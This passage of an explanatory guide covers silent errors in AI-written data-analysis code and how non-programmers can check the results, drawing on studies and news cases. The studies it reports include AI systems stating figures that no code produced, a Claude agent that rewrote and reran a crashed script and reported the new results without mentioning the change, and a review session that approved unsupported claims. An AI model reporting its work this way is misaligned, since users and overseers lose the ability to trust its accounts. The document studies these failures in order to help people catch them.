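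The averages are wrong for a different reason. The owner asked what the average customer spent, but the code calculated the average per row of the merged table. North has three rows for two customers, so the code divided 600 by three instead of two. South also has three rows for two customers, but one of them is the repeated order for 500, so its average is only 4% too high, although its total is 56% too high. By chance, South leads by 2.3 to 1 in both total and average spending, so an owner who compared the two results would think each confirmed the other.

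### Dividing by the wrong number

Every average and percentage depends on what the code divides by, and reports often don't state this. South's share of sales is 70% in the faulty report. With the merge corrected, it is 60% of the sales with a known region, or 32% of all sales. Both corrected figures are correct, but it would be false to write "South made 60% of our sales".

*music-time* (2026), a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a mostly AI-written program that charts the lengths of a band's jams. The slides advise programmers to "write down what one row means before aggregating" (adding up, counting or averaging many rows). After the shop's merge, each row represents a match instead of an order, so averaging the amounts gives an average per match, which is not a useful figure.

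Code can also go wrong by averaging averages. North's three orders average 200 and South's two average 450. Averaging those two figures gives 325, but the average of all five orders is 300, because North has more orders.

Errors can occur when code calculates subtotals and later treats them as ordinary data. A correct summary table might list North at 600, South at 900 and a total of 1,500. If the next step calculates percentages from the whole column, it divides by 3,000 instead of 1,500 and gives North 20%, South 30% and the total row 50%. These percentages add up to 100%, so checking their sum would not reveal the error.

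Sometimes the code compares totals when it should compare averages. *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, a small test that the data scientist Nate Rosidi published on KDnuggets in September 2026, includes a file of yearly sales for eight regions. When asked which region performed best, ChatGPT chose Asia-Pacific, which had the highest total. But the file holds 15 years of sales for Asia-Pacific and only one for Latin America, so the totals partly depend on how many years of data each region has. US West has the highest average per year of data, at 291 against 245 for Asia-Pacific.

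"Average" can mean either the mean or the median (the middle value), and the code usually calculates the mean. The shop's six customers spent 300, 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700, so the mean is 467 and the median is 450. If the last customer had spent 7,000, the mean would be 1,517 but the median would still be 450. The mean suits an owner who wants to forecast income from the number of customers, and the median suits one who wants to know what a typical customer spends.

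### Missing values that nobody mentions

Pandas skips blanks when it calculates a mean, as it does in a sum. If the shop's last order, for 700, were blank, the code would average the other six and get 350 instead of 400. If the code filled the blank with zero, the average would be 300.

Skipping blanks does little harm when they are few and fall at random. Rosidi's test shows what can happen otherwise. He put everyday business questions to GPT-5.6 Terra for quick answers and, separately, to GPT-5.6 Luna with more time. One question was whether shipping was getting faster, based on a file of 40 orders from January 2024. Terra answered yes, citing an average delivery time of 3.2 days for orders from the first week and 1.0 day for those from the third.

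Both averages were correct, but seven of the ten orders from the third week had not arrived yet. Only the orders that arrived quickly had a delivery time to average, so the newest weeks would have looked fast even if shipping had slowed down. Luna, working on the same file, warned about this without being asked.

The third file listed Olympic athletes, and Rosidi asked whether height helps them win medals. Terra compared the heights of medalists (176.5 cm) and everyone else (176.2 cm) and concluded that height barely matters. Height was blank in 226 of the 352 rows, so the comparison covered only about a third of the file, and Terra's answer left this out. All the blanks were in rows from before 2016, most of which had neither a height nor a medal, while 80% of the later rows had a medal. Rosidi concluded that the question cannot be answered from this file, which seems right.

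In the shipping case, the code correctly calculated how long delivery took for orders that had already arrived, but that wasn't the question the user asked. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they study how long patients take to recover, since some patients haven't recovered when the study ends. The Kaplan–Meier method suits both problems because it keeps each unfinished case in the calculation for as long as someone observed it. A user who has never heard of the method can still ask how the code treats unfinished cases.

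### The edges of a date range

In the request suggested earlier, the owner asked for orders dated April 1 to June 30, but the code may still leave out most of the last day. If the file records the time of each order, the code may compare that time with "June 30", which pandas reads as midnight at the start of that day. The code would then drop an order placed at 2 p.m. on June 30.

The quarter has 91 days, and losing one would normally lower sales by about 1%, which nobody would notice. For a business that sends its invoices on the last day of the month, the loss could be much larger. Time zones can also drop orders from the last day. Many online systems store times in UTC, so an order placed in New York at nine in the evening on June 30 is dated July 1. Asking for orders "on or after April 1 and before July 1, New York time" avoids both problems.

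The same kind of mistake can affect any cutoff. If the owner wants customers who spent 500 or more, but the cutoff is "more than 500", the result leaves out customer 0104, who spent exactly 500.

### An agent on a hospital's data

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) counted errors of this kind in runs with a known answer. The study used public data on 7,802 eyes with wet age-related macular degeneration, a disease that doctors treat with injections into the eye. The data came from a published study at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, whose researchers had also released their code.

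Wu and colleagues followed Claude Sonnet 4.6 through five stages: proposing a research question, planning the analysis, choosing which eyes to include, running the statistics and writing up the results. In nine of the 27 runs, the agent only proposed questions. In another nine, it received the aims, wrote its own plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it received a detailed plan to follow. Each set of nine was split evenly between Claude's chat window, its coding tool and its more independent Cowork mode.

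The early stages went well. The agent chose the right statistical framework in all nine of its own plans, and 17 of the 18 runs that had to analyze the data finished the analysis. Their Kaplan–Meier results were almost identical. For example, the median time for an eye to reach good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years.

The code often selected the wrong set of eyes. The main analysis should have covered 5,978 eyes, but seven of the nine runs that worked from the agent's own plan used 5,794. They wrongly excluded 184 eyes by applying a strict cutoff, such as "more than 500" instead of "500 or more". Leaving out this 3% of the eyes barely moved the median, so comparing the headline figure with the published one would not have exposed the mistake. Rerunning the job wouldn't have helped either, because all three runs in the chat window and all three in the coding tool made the same mistake.

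With the detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs selected the right number of eyes, but a different error appeared. The plan included an instruction, with an explanation, to leave the number of injections out of the statistical formula, but the agent included that number every time.

That formula estimates a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly two groups reach an outcome. The published ratio was 1.434, meaning that eyes that could read five more letters on the eye chart at the start reached good vision at a 43% higher rate. In four of the eight runs, the agent's ratio was 12% to 15% too low. Wu and colleagues suspect that models follow a plan's instructions about what to include more reliably than its instructions about what to leave out. If that holds for sales data, an instruction such as "leave out refunded orders" needs more checking than most.

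A detailed plan did not guarantee correct code. The agent's most detailed plan also excluded the injection count, but the code then included it. The run with the vaguest plan selected the right eyes and came close to the published ratio.

Five runs gave a ratio of 1.075 per letter, which is nearly the same effect as 1.434 per five letters (1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44). A doctor who knew the usual scale could convert it, but other readers might think the effect was much weaker and conclude that starting vision hardly matters.

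The strangest run used Python, while most of the others used R, another programming language. It split the patients' histories into too many pieces, producing 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This error raised the score for how well the formula predicts outcomes from 0.749 to 0.867, making the faulty analysis look better than the correct one.

None of the 27 runs included a test of whether the data met the assumptions of the statistical method. When Wu and colleagues later asked for such tests explicitly, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs. The agent could usually run the tests, but a user would have had to know to request them.

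The published study is an imperfect answer key, since its formula breaks one of those assumptions and doesn't account for several rows possibly belonging to one patient. The test also used a single dataset that people had already cleaned, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is several versions old. The most useful finding, which probably doesn't depend on the version, is that a headline figure matching the expected one is weak evidence that the code selected the right cases.

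### From the output to the prose

After the code has calculated the results, the model reads them and generates the report one word at a time, including the figures. Online Journalism Blog's *I tested AI tools on data analysis* (2025) notes that answers to data questions are often, but not always, the result of a calculation.

Rosidi's test has several examples of numbers that no code produced. In the shipping file, 22 of the 40 orders had a delivery date, so 18 were pending. Terra's answer ended with a note that only 22 of 50 orders had arrived and 28 were still pending. A reader who checked only the subtraction would have missed the error, because 50 minus 22 is 28.

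The answer on regional sales put Asia-Pacific's sales at "$3.68M" and its share of revenue at 32%. In the file, the region's sales total 3,675, with no currency or unit, and its share is 30.4%. According to the session log, the AI displayed some code but did not execute any of it. Sourati and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did something similar on most KramaBench tasks, answering without opening the files.

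Running the code doesn't guarantee a correct report either. In one of the slower runs, Luna queried the file and then wrote that Asia-Pacific's sales were more than 60% above those of US West and US East combined. The real gap was 2.8%. A second comparison in the same paragraph was correct, and a reader couldn't have told from the wording which of the two was wrong.

Wu and colleagues found fewer problems of this kind. They compared each summary with the log of its run, line by line, and the numbers matched in nearly all cases, possibly because their agent had clear instructions to report the statistical results directly, while Rosidi's questions invited commentary. Copying a printed number seems fairly safe, but the risk is greater when the model adds a total, ratio or comparison that the code never printed.

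One summary in the clinical study matched the numbers but not the original script. That script had crashed, and the agent fixed it, reran it and reported the new results without mentioning the change. Someone who later checked the original script would not have been checking the code that produced those results.

A written summary can be wrong even when its numbers are copied correctly. Wu and colleagues judged 8 of the 17 written summaries fully satisfactory and found minor issues in 7. The other two contained errors that could mislead a doctor. One claimed that a particular drug worked better for reaching good vision, which the published study did not find. The other came from the run with too many rows, in which one result had reversed direction. It said that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time, and it presented this as a finding while calling it paradoxical.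 Such an odd result should have prompted a second look at the code.

#### Asking for a review

Rosidi then pasted each first answer into a new session with the same file and asked the model to verify every number for an executive presentation.

| Claim | First answer | After the review | What the file supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in the file | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Average delivery time | 2.6 days | 2.6 days | 2.6 from shipping, 6.1 from ordering |
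| Shipping speed | Getting faster | Getting faster | Too many recent orders still open to tell |
| Height, medalists and others | 176.5 and 176.2 cm | 176.4 and 175.5 cm | 176.5 and 176.2 cm, in a third of the rows |

The review corrected the invented number of orders and counted the 18 undelivered ones properly, but then approved the claim about shipping speed, which those 18 orders undermine. On the Olympic file, in a session that had run no code, it rightly corrected a medal share based on records instead of athletes. But it also replaced a correct average height with one that Rosidi could not reproduce from any consistent grouping of the data, and concluded that taller athletes do win more medals.

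Rosidi counts the 2.6 days as an error because a customer's wait begins with the order. This is a bit harsh, since many companies measure delivery from the day of shipping. The more serious fault is that the short answer didn't say which dates it used. His test is small, with three files, one company's models and a handful of runs. The files also come from his own site's interview questions, which may contain deliberate traps. The test can show that these errors happen but not how often.

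### Errors that reached readers

*One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), by the software company Workiva, reports a poll of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives. Of the executives, 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. Yet 84% of them were at least somewhat confident in AI output that no person had reviewed. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* adds that the question about confidence referred to an annual report, and that 45% were "very" confident.

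Workiva sells reporting software and benefits if companies worry about this. Its question also groups together errors of different seriousness, such as a wrong number in a board paper and one in a published account, and an "AI error" could be a badly written sentence or a wrong calculation. On the other hand, it counts only errors that an audit caught, so it may miss others. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports that 47% of investors in the same survey said they actively search company disclosures for AI errors.

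The second figure is higher, but the evidence for it is weaker. In *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached* (2026), Macabacus, which sells software that builds and checks financial models, announces the results of a survey of its own users. The headline refers to errors that reached a client, but according to Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, the question covered both clients and internal decision-makers and asked what respondents believed had happened in the past year. Of the 62%, he writes, 46% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed", so they were guessing. The announcement mentions 75,000 users but not how many of them answered.

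Neither survey reports what the errors were, and publicly confirmed cases of a wrong calculation in AI-written code are rare. Most known scandals involve invented references. The accountancy body ACCA counts four in about a year at the largest accounting firms. Deloitte Australia, for example, refunded part of its fee for a government report. According to Fortune (2025), the corrected version removed made-up quotes from a judge and references to reports that don't exist. Deloitte said the report's findings were unaffected.

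False references may dominate the news because anyone with a search engine can check them. An outsider needs the data and the code to find a wrong total, and companies rarely publish either. Critics found the mistaken formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's debt paper only after they obtained the spreadsheet. One of the few documented cases of a silent error in AI-written code comes from a classroom. The UT Austin slides describe a fallback in the band program that produced valid rows with the wrong dates.

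The best-documented recent case of a false figure from an AI assistant began with a human mistake. In June 2026 Michael Roberts, an economist at the University of Hawaiʻi, published a report arguing that the island of Oʻahu needs no new power plants because large solar farms are cheaper. According to Civil Beat (2026), he had used the 2018 price of solar power, 8 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, when the current price was 21 to 23 cents. The local electric company pointed this out, and Roberts quickly issued a correction.

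The correction contained a worse error, a claim that prices for solar power with battery storage on the US mainland had been "flat to falling" between 2018 and 2024, when they had doubled. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *UHERO fellow admits error in energy report came from AI* (2026) reports that an AI assistant had wrongly summarized a study by Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory. Roberts withdrew the report on July 7. In his own audit, he found further mistakes, including one that overstated the cost of a rival gas project, though he still thinks solar is the cheapest option.

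As far as the public accounts show, no faulty code was involved. The wrong statement was in the prose, in the kind of sentence that readers remember better than a table. The same dispute also involved a spreadsheet error. The Hawaiʻi State Energy Office's *Alternative Fuels, Repowering and Energy Transition Study Updated* corrects an Excel formula in which a misplaced parenthesis had substituted the cost of one fuel for another.

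Roberts, a professional economist, knew the subject and could have opened the Berkeley study. He told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that he had not checked what the assistant wrote. "It looked right to me," he said.

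## What people check when they cannot read the code

Someone who asks a model to analyze a spreadsheet has no published study or known right answer to check the result against. The code is available, but they can't read it, so they can only read the model's account of what it did, look at the result, and judge whether both make sense.

### Marketing staff paid to find mistakes

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well people can check AI analyses without reading the code. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development, used marketing data at least monthly, and had no professional experience in programming or data science. The participants reviewed eight AI analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional TV company. For each one, they saw a plain-English account of the methods and results, but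 no code.

The test encouraged participants to be suspicious of the AI's work. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, the ten people caught none of the flaws consistently, and many were noticed by only one person. All ten missed some flaws that Virk and Liu call safety-critical, meaning that a company could make a bad decision if nobody spotted them.

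One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000. People could notice this without technical knowledge by comparing the request with the account of the work, but only five of the ten did.

Spotting other flaws took knowledge that marketing people have. When asked why sales peaked on certain dates, the AI ignored holidays, and most participants didn't object. In another task, the AI had to find the settings that would maximize sales. It considered only values within the range the company had already tried, so it could never recommend spending more on advertising than before, and no participant noticed.

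Virk and Liu suspected that the AI's decisions were hard to see in long paragraphs, and that readers couldn't think of what else the AI might have done. They ran a second survey with 18 new people and new AI responses. Each person saw half the analyses as separated steps, and the other half the same way but with two alternatives listed under each step. Nine people saw each version of a task.

Eight of nine people found the pricing flaw with separated steps, compared with five of ten in the original format. With the alternatives added, four of nine found it. The groups are too small to prove that the format caused these differences. If the format had no effect, a gap as large as the one between the first two groups would appear by chance about one time in seven.

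The alternatives had mixed effects on the other tasks. In four of the eight, the people who saw them found the most flaws, though not the flaws that the alternatives pointed to. Virk and Liu think the lists of alternatives may have prompted people to think harder in general. When the alternatives were technical, they seemed to hinder people.

One analysis, for example, judged a sales forecast by its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and actual sales. The result was about 134 million. Its square root, about 11,600, is in the same units as sales but means little without a typical week's sales for comparison. The alternatives for this step were two other technical measures. A reader could find the flaw just by noticing that the number was impossible to interpret.

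These were small surveys, and the AI was Llama 3.1 70B, a model far behind today's best. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but people wouldn't necessarily be better at finding the ones that remain.

The test was partly easier than real work, because Virk and Liu left out mistakes that show only in the code and corrected the AI's descriptions where they didn't match the code. The shop's owner has no such guarantee. The AI could describe a step as "matched each order to its customer" when the code had dropped one order and doubled another. The test was harder in other ways, because the participants didn't know the company and several tasks involved prediction models that a shop owner would rarely ask for.

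### How people who can program check

People who can read code have more ways to check an analysis. In a 2023 study, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professional analysts review AI-written analyses. The analysts could see an explanation, the code, charts, and the data tables at each stage. They usually began by working out what the AI had done, and checked whether the data made sense once something looked wrong. If a silent error leaves nothing looking wrong, an analyst who works in this order may never check the data.

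Gu and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented example. An online seller wants to know how many items bought in November were returned. The AI answers five. The seller's analyst reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the number. Two of the analyst's colleagues work out the answer on their own, one in a spreadsheet and one in Python, and both get two. The AI counted units, while the colleagues counted distinct products. Both are reasonable readings of "items", so the analyst could have understood every line of the code and still missed the problem.

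*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) collects accounts from researchers who write code, nearly all of them in the United States. The median respondent had programmed for six years. Each described one task they had used AI for and how they decided the result was acceptable, and some mentioned several checks.

| Check | Share of 506 accounts |
|---|---|
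| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite, a set of automatic tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |

The most common check is running the code, which catches only errors that cause a visible failure. The most common task was handling data, which included merging tables, and 26 of the 121 accounts of this task mentioned running the code and no other check.

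The figures are probably too low, because people don't always write down everything they did. Someone who wrote "I tested it" may also have compared the totals, but O'Brien and colleagues counted that answer only as running the code. The survey dates from 2025, when few respondents used agents that test their own work.

The respondents also rated how confident they were in their ability to judge the AI's output. This confidence was not reliably related to which checks they reported or how many. It tended to be higher among people who were more confident in the tool or in their own ability to do the task alone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that trust may partly replace checking, though the written accounts may also be too brief to show a connection. Either way, a colleague's assurance that they checked the figures is more useful if they can say which check they did.

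Chat logs sometimes show errors that people miss and so can't report themselves. O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 scientists for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, and most said they could catch mistakes in generated code. She also read some of their conversations with the AI.

One scientist had asked ChatGPT for a program that followed the steps in a published paper, which included smoothing a signal and removing duplicate events. The program smoothed over a window twice as long as it should have and removed no duplicates, although a comment in the code read "merge close bursts". The scientist noticed nothing until O'Brien asked about it. Comments are the part of a program that a non-programmer can read, and this one described a step that didn't work.

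Another scientist asked ChatGPT to add a feature to a program that recorded from a camera. The new version left out the lines that turned the camera on. The missing recordings revealed the mistake the next day. If the mistake had affected only one camera in ten, the loss might have continued for much longer.

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who create software by describing it to an AI. A third were non-developers, a third novices and a third professionals. The three groups agreed to a similar extent that AI-written code can look correct but behave incorrectly.

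Most non-programmers already know that AI makes mistakes, so they would learn nothing new from another warning. But non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI to try again instead of looking for the cause, and more likely than either other group to give up on a problem because they couldn't understand the code. They were also the only group in which anyone reported never checking code before using it, while about 45% of professionals said they always did.

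### How the public checks

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by Google and the Ad Council, a nonprofit that runs public-service advertising, of people who use AI for any purpose. In May 2025, 70% of 1,503 people in the United States said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. They were also asked, in an open question, whether and how they check the results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never.

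A quarter of those 890 people compared the AI's answer with other sources, often using a search engine. This works well for public facts, but no website lists the shop's sales in South. The owner's only other source is the original files, and comparing a report with them takes more work than a search.

Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that this trigger fails when the output contains only errors that are difficult to detect. A silent error in a sales total is usually difficult to detect.

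The survey also asked people to mark the wording they liked in sample notices. They preferred advice such as "Double-check for accuracy!" to general statements that AI makes mistakes. But several wanted to know what the advice meant in practice, a question that someone with an AI-written sales report could also have. One wrote, "I would like to know how they want us to double check."

### Why wrong results pass

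Most people who cannot read the code check whether the results look plausible, as spreadsheet users do when they rely on common sense. This catches only errors that put a result outside the range the person expects. Suppose the shop's owner expects South to have sold between 500 and 1,500 last quarter. The faulty report puts South at 1,400 when the correct figure is 900, and the owner accepts it. The owner would have immediately rejected a total of 16,800 from a merge with no key.

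People also judge a result by its form instead of its content. O'Brien describes an earlier study in which a spreadsheet user accepted a summary table because it had the right shape, although its numbers were wrong. Yet analysts in Gu and colleagues' study successfully used quick looks at shape and column names. Experience may explain the difference. O'Brien notes that the more experienced analysts in that study tended to decide what the data should look like and then check whether it did. When people have no such expectation to compare a table with, it tends to look fine to them even if it is wrong.

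Missing steps are harder to see than wrong ones. Virk and Liu's participants pointed out mistakes in what the AI had done more often than steps it had left out. In one task, the AI had to add factors to the data that might help predict sales, and no participant in the first survey named a factor it should have included. The students in the 1984 study also had trouble noticing steps they had skipped themselves.

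#### Explanations that raise trust

People who cannot read the code can ask the AI to explain its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how explanations affect people's judgment. Each of 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. The AI's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

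| What came with the AI's answer | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but most when the AI was wrong.

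Whether explanations or sources are better overall depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a share *a* of cases, people are correct in 78.2*a* + 17.2(1 − *a*) percent of cases with explanations alone and 73.4*a* + 31.8(1 − *a*) percent with sources alone. The two are equal when *a* is about 0.75. Above that, explanations lead to more correct answers in total, but people are more likely to miss the AI's remaining mistakes. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

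When the AI was wrong, people reached the right answer 30.3% of the time if its explanation contained contradictions, compared with 16.7% if the explanation was consistent. Contradictions are a useful clue, but a model that writes more fluently may produce fewer of them without being right more often.

Links to sources helped mainly the people who opened them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked a link were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

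People can check an answer to a general-knowledge question against a web page, but a data analysis has no such page. The nearest equivalent is the original file or an intermediate table from the calculation. An explanation of the method, however clear, is not a source, and the same model usually wrote both the explanation and the code.

#### Effort and growing trust

Many people use AI to save time, and checking uses up some of the time saved. One person in Kelley and colleagues' survey explained that they use AI "to be quick and that's an extra step". Reading code is most useful when the code is long and complicated, but a researcher in O'Brien and colleagues' survey admitted to reading less of it the longer and more complicated it became, and to relying more on running it to see what happened.

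Trust can also grow because errors are silent. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 577 people. Each person first saw ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, and whether each attempt had succeeded. They then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents for those who had seen three and 21 cents for those who had seen five.

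People trust a tool less when it fails, at least when someone shows them the failures. An owner whose sales reports contain silent errors sees no failures and has no reason to trust the tool less. The experiment did not test this, but it fits with some people telling Kelley and colleagues that they had checked AI's answers at first and stopped as they came to trust them.

### Watching the work in steps

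People who build a spreadsheet themselves at least know what they meant each formula to do. Thorne and Collins expect AI to weaken this protection against errors, because a spreadsheet's structure is harder to inspect when its owner didn't write the formulas. One response is to have the user follow the work as the AI does it, instead of only checking the finished file.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, an Excel add-in. After each important change, Pista's agent explains what it did and why, shows the formula and its input cells, and waits for the user to ask a question, correct the step or let it continue.

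Sixteen people tried Pista, 12 of them graduate students and the rest professionals in financial analytics. All had used Excel. Each did one task with Pista and another with an ordinary agent, which made all its changes and then summarized them. The tasks resembled the shop's and involved looking up prices on another sheet, totaling revenue and removing duplicates that differed only in capitalization.

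Participants found an average of 2.12 issues per session with Pista and 1.75 with the ordinary agent, including issues that the tool itself pointed out. They met 53% of the tasks' requirements with Pista and 50% without it. With so few people, chance could explain both differences. Perhaps more importantly, participants missed about half the requirements either way, although the tasks were short and a financial analyst had judged them clear.

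Pista improved understanding. Participants' explanations of what the agent had done and why covered more steps, reasons and formulas. Participants also felt more in control and trusted Pista more. One said that because of this trust they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. If many users react that way, clearer steps could lead to less checking.

The results of Virk and Liu's pricing task are more hopeful, since nearly everyone noticed the single tested price once it was in a separate step. Steps may help most when their descriptions make the mistake visible. A step labeled "keep only orders with a matching customer" could show the owner that orders might go missing, but one labeled "combine the two files" would not, even if both ran the same code.

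### What the user knows and a programmer does not

The argument for trusting users to do the checking is that they know things that aren't in the code. A programmer who read the shop's code would recognize an inner merge, but wouldn't know whether the second row for customer 0104 was a typing mistake or a second account, or that 0106 is a regular customer and the shop's biggest buyer. The owner knows both. Without such knowledge, reading code is not enough either, as Jin and Zhu found with the SQL tests.

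In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten biologists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. Each used Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own data. When the agent warned one of them that some of the image data looked unreliable, the biologist could confirm this because they remembered that the antibody for one of the measurements had run out. Another objected when the agent chose a stain that didn't seem suited to the step. Both biologists relied on knowledge that someone who knew only programming would not have had.

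All ten biologists checked results against the tissue images. All ten also said they would not trust a result they couldn't see, even with a full explanation and the code, though on average they rated such explanations 3.9 out of 5 for increasing their trust. The agent's plots were often not what they needed, and four of the biologists opened their data in a separate image viewer.

Hugie and colleagues did not measure whether the analyses were correct, so their study can't show how many errors the biologists caught using their own knowledge. One participant realized afterward that they had trusted a plot without checking the code behind it. Another reported that some of the cell types the analysis had assigned were wrong.

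In Virk and Liu's study, by contrast, most participants accepted an analysis that ignored holidays, even though they knew that holidays affect sales. Virk and Liu conclude that people find it hard to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting, even when the account of the analysis explains the jargon.

The form of the evidence may explain much of the difference. The biologists could compare a result with the kind of image they look at every day. The marketing staff had only a text about statistical methods, and some of them asked for charts or concrete figures. "We're just supposed to trust the results," one chief marketing officer complained. The biologists were also working with their own data, while the marketing staff were working with someone else's.

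If people check results against what they know of the business, a report with one total per region would give the shop's owner little help, because nobody remembers a region's sales to the nearest hundred. The owner would be much more likely to notice that customer 0106 was missing from a list of the quarter's biggest customers. Knowing the business would also not help with an error that moves a figure only slightly, as when Claude wrongly excluded 184 patients' eyes from the hospital data.

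None of these studies gave the same faulty analysis to business staff and to programmers, so we don't know how often one group catches what the other misses. Expertise can make some errors harder to catch. Hugie and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The experts gave more weight to the AI's inaccurate estimates when these agreed with their own initial errors. An owner who has always thought South was by far the stronger region could easily accept a report that shows it at 1,400 against 600.

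## Checks that need no code reading

A shop owner reading a finished report usually has only a rough sense of the shop's sales to compare it with. The checks below give the owner exact numbers, either written down before the model starts or worked out from a few rows. Thorne and Collins recommend such comparisons because they require no extra care or skill. The checker assumes an error has already happened and looks for two numbers that disagree. Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency company, once paid out A$10.5 million by mistake and did not notice for seven months because nobody compared the payment with the intended refund.

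The checks appear in the order in which an owner would use them. The times are rough estimates for someone comfortable with Excel.

### Row counts and control totals

Before uploading anything, the owner should open each file, clear any filters, and write down the number of rows and the sum of each important column. This takes about three minutes, because Excel shows the count and sum of selected cells at the bottom of the window. The shop's orders file has seven rows that add up to 2,800, and the customers file has six rows. The 2,800 is a control total, a sum from the original file that the owner compares with the same sum after each step.

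The practice of checking a total against a separate source comes from accounting. Panko and Ordway (2005), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, give the example of a movie theater where one person sells the tickets, another collects them, and the manager compares the two counts at the end of the day. *Leveraging User Profile and Behaviour to Design Practical Spreadsheet Controls* (2011) recommends that finance staff put totals from a separate source next to the spreadsheet's own.

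A control total from outside the file, such as the shop's till or bank statement, is better still. If someone had typed the last order as "700 USD", Excel would leave it out of the sum, and so might the model's code. In that case both would get 2,100 and the check would pass, but the till or bank statement would still show 2,800. According to Panko and Ordway, Britain's customs agency had software that looked for numbers entered as text, because people had entered them that way to lower their tax.

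The owner can then ask: "After you load the files, and after every later step, run code that prints the number of rows and the sum of the amounts. Show me the printed output, and don't change anything to make the totals agree." Reading the output takes about five minutes. Some steps should lower the numbers, such as one that keeps a single quarter from a year of orders. For those steps, as Third Bit advises, the rows kept plus the rows dropped must equal the rows before the step, and the same goes for the amounts.

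The owner shouldn't tell the AI the expected total. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection (2026)*, models looked for mistakes in passages of text, and some prompts included the number of mistakes to expect. When the prompt gave that number, GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for finding the right mistakes stayed at 0.20. A sum printed by code is harder to influence than a count made by reading, but withholding the total takes no effort.

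Row counts alone would not help the shop, because the faulty merge lost one row and added another. Row counts are more useful when someone knows how many rows to expect. In the hospital study, comparing the number of eyes with the published number would have exposed the mistake, which did not show up in the median.

### Rows that don't fit

To find the rows that caused a wrong control total, the owner can ask: "List every order whose customer number is not in the customers file, every customer number that appears more than once in either file, and every customer without a region. Include the amounts."

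For the shop, the code should list customer 0106 as missing, with an order for 700, and customer 0105 as having no region, with an order for 600. It should also list 0104 as appearing twice in the customers file and 0101 as appearing twice in the orders file. The owner knows that 0101 ordered twice. The check takes about five minutes for a small shop. If the lists are long, the owner can ask for the number of rows, their total and the ten largest.

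The lists are worth requesting even when the control total matches, because errors can cancel out. The faulty merge added 500 and lost 700, so the errors partly cancelled and its total of 2,600 is only 200 too low. Customer 0101's second order is for 200, so an owner who searched the file for a missing 200 would suspect an order that the code had handled correctly.

### Parts and the whole

The faulty report shows 600 for North and 1,400 for South, a total of 2,000. The control total is 2,800, so the report leaves out 800 of the shop's sales. This check takes about two minutes and works on any finished report, even one that somebody else requested.

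*Checks and Controls in Spreadsheets (2009)* recommends summing a table both across and down and displaying a large red warning if the two grand totals differ. It allows a small tolerance for rounding, which is also needed when a report shows figures in thousands.

Checking that the parts add up to the total is useful only if the total comes from a separate source. David Colver's *Self-Checks In Spreadsheets* (2010) makes this point about balance sheets in financial models, where checking that the two sides balance is useful only if they were calculated independently. If the AI's code calculates "total sales" by adding up the regions in its own table, the total will always match, even if some sales are missing. The owner should compare the sum of the regions with the total written down before the upload, and can also ask the AI to show sales without a known region on a separate line.

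### One customer and one average by hand

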